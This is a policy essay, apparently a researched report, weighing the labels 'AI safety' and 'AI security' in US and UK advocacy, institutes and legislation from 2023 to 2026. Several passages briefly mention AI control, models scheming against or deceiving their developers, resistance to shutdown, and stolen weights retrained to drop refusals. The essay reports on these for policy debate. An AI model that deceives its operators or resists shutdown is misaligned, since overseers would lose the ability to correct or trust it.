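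The Paris summit gives the essay some support. Britain declined to sign the closing statement, partly because it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI also reports that many observers attributed the American refusal to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. A statement about security might have met both objections. But foreign adversaries are an easier answer to "What harm might be done to us?" than runaway AI, and Vance gave that answer in Paris. The essay's argument depends on leaders seeing the technology itself as a threat, and a different title for the summit would not have persuaded them of that.

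Advocates who talk about security also have to say what the threat is. In Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024), Ted Lieu, the Democrat who helped lead the House task force, said that fear of advanced models was not enough to justify legislation, and that he would first have to know which danger a law was supposed to prevent. An official can picture a stolen model or a cyberattack on a hospital more easily than "unsafe AI". Large AI companies made use of this in 2025, when they advised the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan. According to Just Security, Anthropic and Google both stressed the national security implications of the most advanced models.

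The best evidence for the argument is what the Trump administration did later. Kratsios, who mocked "x-risk evals" at the standards agency, suggested in mid-2025 that the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could test whether AI models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Vance, who had dismissed safety in Paris, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of large technology companies about the security of their models. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, describes both episodes in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

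But Vance and Bessent were also responding to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities that Anthropic was about to release. On the day Anthropic announced it, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest American banks. An official who had dismissed safety warnings in 2025 might have listened in 2026 whatever the warnings were called. At most, the word "security" let men who had publicly scorned "safety" act without taking back what they had said.

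### People who expect an opponent

Security engineers are used to expecting an adversary. This habit is useful to anyone worried about loss of control, because a capable AI system that hides its aims from its operators is also an adversary, and testing it is more like vetting a possible spy than inspecting a boiler. Some advocates therefore want to use the word "security" to attract people with a security background.

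The *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025) brought together AI developers, cybersecurity experts and policy specialists on the eve of the Paris summit. Talks covered hijacking robots through jailbreaks and protecting models with secure hardware. Buck Shlegeris gave one called "AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care". AI control is a set of methods for getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its operators. The talk's title suggests Shlegeris thought security professionals did not yet see this as part of their job.

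The SL5 Task Force has recruited more widely. Its name refers to the highest level on a scale of protection for AI models, meant to withstand the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports over 50 participants, among them decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The group's motto begins "A safe future routes through strong security", which presents security as a means to safety. Many of these people know how to run a data centre that a foreign intelligence service wants to enter, but would have had no obvious reason to join a group about AI ethics or the philosophy of machine minds.

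The "security" label has also begun to spread to people who already worked on AI safety. Testifying to the House for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) said "a team of AI security researchers" had been largely right in predicting that the top score on one test of AI systems' programming ability would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year. Two of the four forecasters, Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn, are also authors of a well-known paper on whether AI models scheme against their developers, a central topic in AI safety. The forecast itself had little to do with attackers.

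The most ambitious attempt to reach security officials is the Frontier Security Institute, which the Center for AI Safety founded in Washington in June 2026. The Center is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, later used the language of nuclear deterrence in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. In the Center's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), he says that frontier AI "is now a national security technology" and that defence institutions need partners who understand both AI and defence. The announcement describes the institute as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

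The Center hired people those institutions would recognise as their own. Isaac "Ike" Harris, who runs the institute, served 23 years in the Navy, commanded a destroyer and advised the secretary of defense on China and technology. According to the podcast *WarTalk NatSec in Congress AI Evals for War*, he was also the Republicans' technology lead on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a former acting secretary of commerce. AE Studio had asked for messengers who did not have to pretend, and Harris comes close to fitting that description.

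A preview version of the Frontier Security Institute's website, made shortly before the launch, addressed its two audiences differently. *For AI Researchers* told scientists that "AI Safety is the larger mission", while *For National Security Leaders* opened with military doctrine and the buying of AI systems. *Built for the decisions that actually get made* promised work that would outlast "whichever administration is in power", so the founders seem to have wanted the word "security" to do more than gain them access to the Trump administration.

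The institute also differs from the Center in more than name, because defence officials have needs of their own. Its first projects include securing advanced models, which most safety researchers would welcome, and studying how military operators test and use them. Harris is interested in how to evaluate a model "for a war you can only fight once", that is, how to find out whether it will work when soldiers depend on it. A more reliable model is safer in some respects, but this work also helps the Pentagon adopt AI faster, which some people who signed the 2023 statement may not have intended.

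### The plain meaning of the word

The word "security" already describes much of the field's work. Engineers who stop a foreign government from stealing a model are doing security, and so are those who test whether a model can break into a power company's network. Specialists in preventing the deliberate spread of disease already call their field biosecurity, so testing whether a chatbot would help a terrorist grow a pathogen is as much biosecurity as AI safety.

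Security topics took up more of the field's attention in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum published Meserole's testimony as *The AI Security Landscape*. It covers "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, and models that can attack critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *After Mythos* offers the government a "national security playbook" and begins with the theft and sabotage of model weights. It argues that most leading AI companies are vulnerable to capable states and criminals, who could use stolen weights to copy American models or find weaknesses in systems already in use.

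Theft of a model's weights also matters for safety in the broader sense. A company may spend months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can retrain it to comply and run it without the company's monitoring. Most other safeguards therefore depend on securing the weights. This includes safeguards against loss of control, since the company cannot correct or shut down a copy that somebody else is running.

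Accuracy is a better reason than tactics for saying "security", because it doesn't depend on who is in office. But it justifies the word only for work that involves an attacker, and perhaps for work on AI systems that behave like attackers. Research on why a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose, for example, wouldn't qualify.

### Which word with whom

The Alliance for Secure AI launched in June 2025 with a form of the word "security" in its name. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a former organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years. By the end of the month, the group was spending six figures on two advertisements in the Washington area (The Hill, *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance*, 2025). The one on Fox News and Newsmax showed Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity",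 which Musk put at "likely 20 percent". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, then warned that technology companies would eliminate their workers' jobs. The one on MSNBC and CNN showed the journalist Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders talking about jobs.

In The Hill's account, neither advertisement mentions national security. The Alliance used different speakers for each audience but kept the worry about work in both. It raised extinction only with conservatives, although many advocates consider that the hardest subject to raise with them, and Cruz had mocked the idea in the Senate a year earlier. The Alliance also writes a weekly policy brief for legislators and their staff. Its practice suggests that a group can adopt a security name without making a security argument, and that well-chosen messengers may achieve some of what people expect from the label.

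The Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm use different terms. The lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, says it exists to maintain American leadership in AI and "protect against AI-related national security threats". The Center keeps the older term, "AI safety", for the general public. Its *Newsroom* announces a head of public engagement whose job is to turn "frontier AI safety research" into stories for people outside the field.

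Few organisers of student, city or professional groups have said publicly which label they use with which audience, so the evidence comes mostly from how the groups describe themselves. The student groups at Georgia Tech, George Mason University and UCLA all have "AI Safety" in their names, though AI Safety at UCLA describes the technical side of its work as "the alignment and security of intelligent systems". The AI Safety Awareness Group Seattle advertised a public workshop by asking about job losses and whether people will start dating AI assistants. Horizon, which recruits experts for federal offices, consistently writes about "AI security". This is roughly the pattern one would expect if "safety" is a liability mainly in Washington, but it could also arise if the student groups had never thought about which label to use.

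Torres, a volunteer advocate, lists "Change your message per audience" among the things not to do in *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a page of notes for people who visit legislators. Torres's accompanying handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, keeps "safety" in its title. Yet Torres tells visitors to ask for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) under the powers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence. Torres also recommends mentioning that a former head of the armed forces supports the idea. An advocate can evidently keep the word "safety" and still ask the security agencies to act.

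*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, published by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, is the fullest first-hand account of such meetings. In it, García Martínez describes briefing British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of the lawmakers she met signed a statement about extinction when asked, though people had told her team that lawmakers never would. She did not soften the claim, but she avoided making it on her own authority. She first showed lawmakers the 2023 statement and let them read the names of its signatories, including Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs, then explained why such people were worried.

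ControlAI later used security language too. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* counts more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a "national security threat", and says the group tells them about the dangers "without mincing words". His account and García Martínez's weaken the claim that advocates must choose between speaking frankly and being heard. They are weaker evidence of what would persuade American conservatives, who, unlike British politicians, had spent two years hearing that "AI safety" was a plot against free speech. The British lawmakers had also agreed to meet ControlAI, which was asking for their support and reported the results itself.

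### One request in two vocabularies

Consider a single request, that somebody outside the company should test the most capable AI models before their release. In safety terms it might go like this:

> Engineers must show that a bridge will carry several times its heaviest load. Drug companies test a medicine in stages, and regulators certify an aircraft before it takes passengers. AI companies do not fully understand how their models work, and some models have schemed against their developers in experiments. A company should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

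García Martínez uses the examples of the bridge, the medicine and the aircraft to argue that AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, that those industries must meet strict safety standards, and that AI should therefore meet them too. To reject this conclusion, an opponent has to deny the comparison or argue that the other standards are too strict. García Martínez can also cite a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe first.

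The same request in security terms has a different cast:

> A model that finds flaws in the software of banks and power grids is a weapon for whoever gets hold of it. Foreign intelligence services and criminals will use it as soon as they can. The government should examine such a model before release to learn what an enemy could do with it and repair the weakest systems first.

The Trump administration issued something close to this in June 2026, in an executive order and a memorandum on national security. According to Horizon's guide, developers may share a model with the government before release under a voluntary framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, which the NSA's director will use to decide which models the framework covers.

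| | In safety terms | In security terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The public should not bear the risk of an unproven product | The government must know what an enemy could do |
| Examples | Bridges, medicines, aircraft, models that scheme | Attacks on banks and power grids, biological weapons, stolen models |
| Who has to find out | The developer, who must prove the model safe | The government, which must measure the danger |
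| Likely American agencies | A standards body or a civilian regulator | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA |
| What testers need | Early access, computing power and specialists | Early access, computing power and specialists |

The agencies involved change the most. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* quotes the US AI Safety Institute's mission to "help define and advance the science of AI safety". That mission made the institute the obvious place to take the first version of the request. Its successor, CAISI, already had agreements with the leading developers and experience of testing for cyber and biological dangers, but the June order gives its parent agency only a consulting role. OpenAI and others objected, arguing that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, so even people who accept the security reasons can dispute who should act on them.

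Using the word "security" does not determine whether testing is compulsory. The first version requires proof and the June framework is voluntary, but Horizon notes reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed for the voluntary approach. A government could also require testing on security grounds, as it requires background checks for people who handle secrets.

Many of the tests would also be identical. A laboratory that checks whether a model can help someone make a pathogen will ask it the same questions whether the report goes to a health regulator or an intelligence agency. Tests for loss of control are harder to carry over. They fit the first version, where a model that deceives its developers is a faulty product, but they fit the second only if officials accept that the model itself could be the enemy. The classified test in the June order measures hacking ability,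 so a model that was very good at deception but mediocre at hacking might never come within the framework.

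## The objection that a new name needs a new programme

Most of the arguments for saying "security" assume that officials judge a proposal partly by what its advocates call it. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks officials look at who is asking and what that person asked for last year. He published *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* on 17 February 2025, six days after Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris. It warned campaigners against "reframing without reconsidering", which meant taking the old proposals back to Congress under a new name.

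### Saulus and Paulus

Leicht first explains why advocacy worked in 2023. Few politicians understood AI, and most admitted it, so advocates could bring them a leading scientist who explained the technology and added some warnings. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates several times before founding UK AISI and hosting the first AI summit. Advocates could also frame the subject as they liked, talking to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies. Neither group had heard it described any other way.

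By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though in his view less than they thought. They had less use for neutral experts, and the experts no longer seemed neutral anyway. An aide could find out with one search which side a visitor had taken on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A Republican who heard a clever new argument for a familiar proposal would ask whether the Democrats had wanted the same thing a year earlier.

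Leicht imagines a lobbyist called Saulus, head of AI safety, who has spent years asking Congress to limit the open release of models and warning about loss of control. He then returns as Paulus, head of AI security, with the same requests, and people notice the resemblance. In German, going from Saulus to Paulus means undergoing a real conversion, like the persecutor of Christians on the road to Damascus. This lobbyist has changed only his name and title. Someone will eventually ask him how AI security differs from AI safety, and he can't easily admit that he chose the new term because Republicans prefer the word "security".

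Even if this objection is right, a new name could still get an advocate past the first minute of a meeting. A junior aide may not check whether someone who talks about AI security used to talk about AI safety. But Leicht expected AI policy to become central to economic and foreign policy, and officials check more carefully when a decision matters to them. Cruz's office, for example, had already noticed that the Future of Privacy Forum had reworded an old press release.

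The word "security" also drew suspicion. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "Safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025, the Commerce Department quoted him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

### What Saulus would have to give up

Leicht accepts that advocates can use a new name to signal a new programme, provided they change the programme first. He had heard many conversations about how to signal a shift but few about what the shift should be. He asked which of their 2023 recommendations advocates were willing to drop.

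Leicht's one example of what advocates might give up is their worries about securitisation and an AI arms race. A group that regards competition with China as one of the main dangers will have trouble passing for a national security group. Giving up these worries would be painful, and Leicht doesn't quite recommend it. Within a month he was himself arguing that AI's move into national security was not inevitable. He also suggested that advocates might avoid the kinds of state bills that opponents held against them, even bills they could win.

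Many advocates had already added export controls and secure data centres to their lists of proposals. Leicht judged that this had not removed the political baggage, because support from both parties "has to be bought". The advocates gave up very little by making these additions. A hawkish senator would see two items he liked added to a list he had already rejected, with no sign that the advocates had reconsidered the rest.

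A reader's comment under the post suggests what advocates can lose, quoting a study of the American scientists who campaigned against nuclear testing in the 1950s. The scientists began with moral concerns but found that they had to support the nuclear deterrent to have any influence on policy. Even then, equally qualified scientists disputed their claims in Congress, which damaged their standing as objective experts.

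The post's main weakness as advice is that it never says which concession would be enough. By summer 2026 there was a real bargain to consider in the draft Great American AI Act, published by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte. As Leicht describes it in *The Flood*, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and given CAISI more money. In exchange, the industry would have got preemption, under which federal law would override many state laws on AI development.

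Prominent safety groups refused. Leicht liked the draft, but he admits that it was probably never going to pass and that waiting for better terms was a reasonable bet. Whether to accept preemption was a question about the programme, and calling the bill "safety" or "security" would not have made that question easier to answer.

### Dividing the work

A single organisation can't make every concession at once. An alliance with unions over lost jobs calls for some hostility to technology, which would put off the security officials another campaign needs. Leicht therefore argued in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that different organisations should take different approaches. Some could be openly Republican, others could side with labour, and others could do neutral research without lobbying.

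He thought the existing groups were too alike for this. A few funders had paid for most of them, they recruited from the same places, and they usually backed the same policies, so one group's failure hurt them all. If they disagreed in public, an official who disliked one would have less reason to dismiss the others. "AI security" would then be a natural name for an organisation whose staff cared mainly about security and would sometimes oppose what the safety groups wanted.

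The disagreements have to be real. Leicht warns against "Machiavellian cleverness and pretense", which he thinks rarely works. In a public reply that any Senate aide can find, a reader said pretense was easier than he supposed. The reader argued that a small organisation could present itself as highly conservative while its staff kept up their friendships on the other side, and could fairly easily deny any evidence that someone found.

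### Honest emphasis and borrowed reasons

Choosing a reason to suit the listener is normal and usually harmless. An advocate who wants AI companies to guard their model weights might tell a defence official about Chinese spies and a consumer group about stolen copies that run without safeguards. Both reasons are true, the advocate believes both, and neither listener would feel misled if they heard the other conversation. Leicht does not object to this in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025), and he thinks groups that have long worried about Chinese competition should say so to Republicans.

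True statements can also mislead people. *Reframing the AI Risk*, an essay from 2022, required that any new way of presenting the danger avoid lies and mischaracterisation and survive scrutiny. It then proposed describing dangerous AI as badly checked software, and mentioning systems that behave like agents only after the first argument had become respectable. One commenter objected that talk of "bugs" implies that developers know what they want a model to do and need only program it more carefully. Another expected machine-learning researchers to see through the new vocabulary and accuse its users of "getting sneaky and using euphemisms".

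Leaving something out becomes deceptive when the listener would withdraw support if they knew it. An official who backs tests of models' hacking ability doesn't need to know what an advocate thinks about extinction. But if the advocate wants the tests as a first step towards halting AI development, and knows the official would not support them for that purpose, the official hasn't really agreed to what the advocate is doing.

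It is worse for advocates to give reasons that are not their own. Suppose an advocate wants America and China to slow down together but tells a senator that testing will help America win the race. Even if the claim about testing is true, the senator now has a false idea of what the advocate wants, and a reason to support other measures that the advocate would hate.

Something similar happened in 2025. Leicht writes that AI policy groups had spent months repeating that America must win the AI race, and that the Trump administration used the same language when it scrapped Biden's limits on chip exports and opened the way to large sales in the Middle East. Most people working on advanced AI policy opposed this. The groups' share of the blame is probably small, since the administration could have justified the policy in other terms, but they had made the argument easier to use against them.

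An advertising campaign against Trahan's draft by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, is harder to judge. According to Leicht, the campaign left out the draft's safety merits and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

The group openly opposed preemption, so its main reason was one it actually held. If its staff also believe that state laws prevent such harms, the advertisements were lurid but ordinary politics. More troubling, they did not mention that the draft also contained rules for advanced AI of a kind that safety groups had long wanted. This account comes only from Leicht, who wanted the draft to get a better hearing.

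*AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* suggests building a coalition more candidly, by working with people who fear concentrated power for partly different reasons and telling them plainly what the safety movement's agenda is. Allies would then know the agenda from the start instead of discovering it later.

### When the audiences compare messages

If advocates tell each party what it likes to hear, both parties are likely to find out. Leicht writes that Republican operatives can recognise a recent convert, and that they then see a group they had considered a fairly neutral expert as one more political actor. Democrats may remember the same group as a traitor. He also mentions organisations that had always felt closer to the Republicans but pretended otherwise under Biden, and so looked opportunistic when they finally stated their real views.

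The damage can spread to people who never misrepresented themselves. Leicht reported in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that senior administration officials were watching where AI safety money went and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's major funders. He doesn't name the officials, so this is hard to check. He also feared for genuine public support. Earlier that year, 99 senators had voted down a moratorium on state AI laws, in his view because they believed the popular opposition to it was real. If safety groups had quietly organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have used this to discredit the opposition.

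ControlAI avoided most of this problem in Britain by telling lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. The Alliance for Secure AI made different advertisements for conservatives and liberals, but it ran them on television, where either side could see the other's.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Maria Cantwell, who tried to write the AI Safety Institute into law in 2024, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. American advocacy groups that spent two years promising to secure American dominance will have to explain themselves to her, and will soon learn whether Democrats hold that language against them. Nobody has yet shown that Democrats do, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

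### Time, new people and new events

Leicht concedes that people may come to accept a new name. After a Center for AI Security has existed for some years, fewer people will ask what it used to be. But he thinks this would take too long for advocates who expect very powerful AI soon.

The American institute's history supports his view so far. When it became CAISI, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Yet the word "safety" still appeared in the headline of the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), seventeen months after Lutnick removed it. In *The 2026 Midterms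 And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how the mission has changed since the two renamings.

New people are a better answer to the objection. Ike Harris of the Frontier Security Institute did not spend 2023 lobbying for AI safety, so opponents cannot point to his own past advocacy, though anyone can find out that the Center for AI Safety founded his institute. Leicht doubts that opponents could portray the most hawkish officials as part of the safety movement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, "doesn’t really read as an Effective Altruist", he writes. But someone like Michael brings his own priorities, so advocates who recruit such people also get a new programme, which is what Leicht said they needed.

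Events have done more to change the policy debate than either a new name or a new programme. In 2025 Leicht thought it unwise to wait for a warning, since AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) wrote that the debate was transformed "in a matter of days" in spring 2026. In a summer 2026 interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht said that cyber dangers were "freaking out senior officials" and named Bessent and Wiles.

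He was less sure that these officials had drawn any conclusion about other dangers. He told ChinaTalk that the government's new arrangements were "dramatically over-indexed on cyber". Early access to a model like Mythos lets defenders repair their software before attackers can use the model. Early access helps much less with a model that designs new pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against everything it might invent. Trump was still showing "zero interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks" in September, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026).

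### The prediction so far

Leicht's main claim has held up fairly well. The administration acted when a new danger gave it a reason to, and its June 2026 order deals largely with hacking, which makes it much narrower than the programme advocates brought to Washington in 2023. There is no clear case of officials rejecting a proposal presented as "safety" and accepting the same proposal presented as "security". Obernolte's bill comes closest, but its contents shifted towards national security along with its title.

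The amendment on autonomous AI research is some evidence against him, since it put an old safety concern into a security bill. The title may have helped. But George Whitesides proposed the amendment openly as a Democrat and didn't need to present himself as anything else.

In 2025 Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but he was wrong. By November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, Cantwell was calling for enforceable safety standards, and Democratic committee leaders in the House had asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Much of that concern was about jobs, electricity bills and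 children, the kind of issues Leicht had always expected to move more votes than catastrophe.

Leicht has also become less willing to avoid the old name. In a footnote to *The Flood*, he writes that the phrase "AI safety" gives him a slight headache, but that now the risks are clearer, "it feels evasive to call the core drive anything other than AI safety".

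## The case for keeping "safety": what "security" leaves out

Leicht feared that officials would see through the new name, while other critics fear that officials will take it literally. A government office with a mandate for security hires people who understand attackers, counts the attacks it has prevented, and can easily justify turning away problems that don't involve an attacker, including several that people used to bring to AI safety bodies.

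### Bias and discrimination

When Rishi Sunak set up the British institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. The February 2025 renaming removed bias from its remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* set the two statements side by side.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, objected at once. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, accepted that dealing with national security risks is "an essential duty of any government" and praised the quick action on criminal misuse. But he said the government had promised to tackle a much wider range of harms through the AI Safety Institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to. He also pointed out, according to Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes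 AI Security Institute*, that the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had sponsored, treats bias, discrimination and privacy as well-established harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN, in *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), that it was "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of the job of making AI safe.

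A security office would overlook a biased hiring tool because no one involved is an enemy of the state. The developer sold the tool in good faith, the employer bought it to save time, and the applicants it rejects never learn why. The harm can still be large, because any business can now buy software that scans CVs, often using a language model, as Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). A biased model inside many firms' software could reject the same people at all of them, which no single prejudiced manager could do.

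The government's answer is that other bodies handle discrimination. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave the fullest version to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that equality and data protection law applies to AI as it does to older statistical methods. His department had told the committee that organisations remain accountable for discriminatory outputs from the AI they use. This is a good answer in law, because an employer who discriminates by software is as liable as one who does it in person, and UK AISI never had the power to punish either.

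The answer is weaker in practice. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs Britain's equality regulator, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a 35% cut over ten years, while its duties had grown. Neither her commission nor the data protection regulator can refuse approval for an AI product before it goes on sale, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Birtwistle said that recruitment, employment and large parts of the benefits system have no regulator of their own. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

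These regulators and UK AISI could help each other, because the regulators have legal powers but too few technical staff, while the institute has technical staff but no legal powers. Narayan said the institute already talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about what it learns from testing models. An equality regulator has less claim to the same help if bias is outside the institute's remit. The institute was never a watchdog, and this weaker claim to help, probably the main practical loss from the narrowing, is a smaller loss than losing a watchdog would be.

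Defenders of a narrow mandate can reply that it protects the rest of the work. UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026 and was one of the largest and best-funded government efforts on catastrophic AI risks, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since nobody can say how much funding the institute would have received with bias still in its remit. The American record is better evidence, since Ted Cruz used the equity work to attack the whole US institute. Some observers also thought the British institute had been narrow all along. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" instead, complained that the government was "doubling down" on its existing focus on narrow risks (Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion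 Global AI Solutions*).

Birtwistle thought neglecting bias was also politically risky. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that more such scandals could turn the public against AI. A mandate that nobody in government disputes may look much worse to people accused of fraud because of a faulty system.

By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was more concerned with UK AISI's powers than with its scope. It credited UK AISI with world-class technical ability but said the body still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no connection to enforcement. It wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). UK AISI would not gain these powers by putting "Safety" back in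 its name.

### Failures without an enemy

On the day Britain renamed the institute, the Center for AI Policy warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It thought the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. The group accepted that the merits of preventing bias were open to debate, but it worried that AI systems would malfunction in water management, power grids, financial markets or on the battlefield. It compared a policy that covers only misuse to "ignoring the safety of an airplane and only worrying about who the pilot is".

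Security teams plan around what an attacker wants, so they can miss faults that no attacker would benefit from. If a diagnostic system fails to detect a disease in patients over eighty, no spy or criminal gains from it, so the fault may never appear on a list of threats, even if it harms many patients.

Stephenson told the committee that HMRC, the tax authority, had used AI to look for people who kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it identified, the family had not permanently left. Some people had never taken the flight they booked. Others might have flown out and come home over the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, where nobody recorded their return. A security audit could have found the system well protected against intruders and still missed why it wrongly flagged these families.

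Some industries do have regulators responsible for accidents. Stephenson considered healthcare well regulated, and a specialist in medical devices is probably a better judge of a diagnostic tool than a laboratory with close ties to the intelligence services. She was more worried about areas such as social security. Also, if hospitals, banks and councils all build on the same general-purpose model, one flaw may cause trouble in all of them, and each industry's regulator will see only its own part of the problem.

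Another reply is that good security work also finds faults that could cause accidents, because attackers look for faults too. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement that "we can't be secure when AI is unsafe" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). Axios reported that AI researchers and ethical hackers had already begun to check for safety problems during security tests, and expected them to continue whatever governments called the work. Some of the experts it interviewed used "safety" mainly to mean reliability, such as a self-driving car stopping at a red light. Chris Sestito of HiddenLayer objected to sorting problems too rigidly into "the bias side" and "the content side". He also doubted that the new name would do much harm, since he thought everything done before it had been "largely ineffective anyway".

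Safety and security overlap, but only for faults that an attacker could use. If a car sometimes runs red lights when nobody has tampered with it, an engineer needs to count how often that happens, and testing the car against hackers won't provide that number.

### Harm in small amounts

If a hiring tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in 200, and employers use it on ten million qualified applicants a year, it will turn away 50,000 people it should have accepted. These rejections have no single date, no culprit and no list of victims, and most of the 50,000 will assume that a better candidate got the job. A cyberattack that harmed 50,000 people would have all three, and a minister would have to answer questions about it.

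This difference matters most for economic and social harms, which build up over years and which usually no one intends. The UK government's 2023 founding paper for the institute said that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, and that it could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". Birtwistle's complaint about the renaming also covered inequality, jobs and the environment.

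Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, and two co-authors made a related criticism of the American institute's change of name. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes an approach centred on security as well documented and measurable "but potentially narrow". It says "safety" implies a broader commitment to minimise harm and consider long-term risks, including catastrophes. Measurability matters because an agency has to justify its budget. It can report how many attacks a model resisted, but it will struggle to measure a slow loss of people's control over their working lives in a comparable way.

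Carvão and colleagues also analysed the 10,068 public comments sent to the White House on its AI Action Plan. Of the submissions from large technology companies, 41% favoured faster development above all. Nearly 94% of those from civil society focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The commenters aren't typical of the public. The 94% also combines several concerns, so we can't tell from it how many civil society commenters cared about thinly spread harms or about the word "safety".

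One could reply that a laboratory for testing AI models is the wrong place to manage a labour market, since finance ministries, competition authorities and parliaments have the powers to do it. Those bodies should not wait for an AI institute, but Birtwistle doubted that they were filling the gap. He told the committee that the government had replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former Amazon executive, and that the authority had then dropped its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI.

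Some severe harms affect one household at a time. The committee discussed a young person who had killed themselves after consulting an AI system about how to do it. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said chatbots were among the new products that "do not fall squarely" within his regulator's online safety powers. Narayan confirmed that the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither connect users with one another nor search the live web. The government was seeking the power to include them. Until it had that power, a dangerous chatbot could fall outside the remits of both a security institute and a safety regulator.

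### When the danger is the country's own system

Security agencies usually look for threats from outside. If a model built by a domestic company deceives the people who run it, the danger comes from a firm whose success the government may be counting on. The usual remedies help little, because protecting a model from theft doesn't change how it behaves for its owner. The Center for AI Policy noted in its February 2025 warning that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. Such findings did not clearly belong in an office that began every case by looking for a perpetrator.

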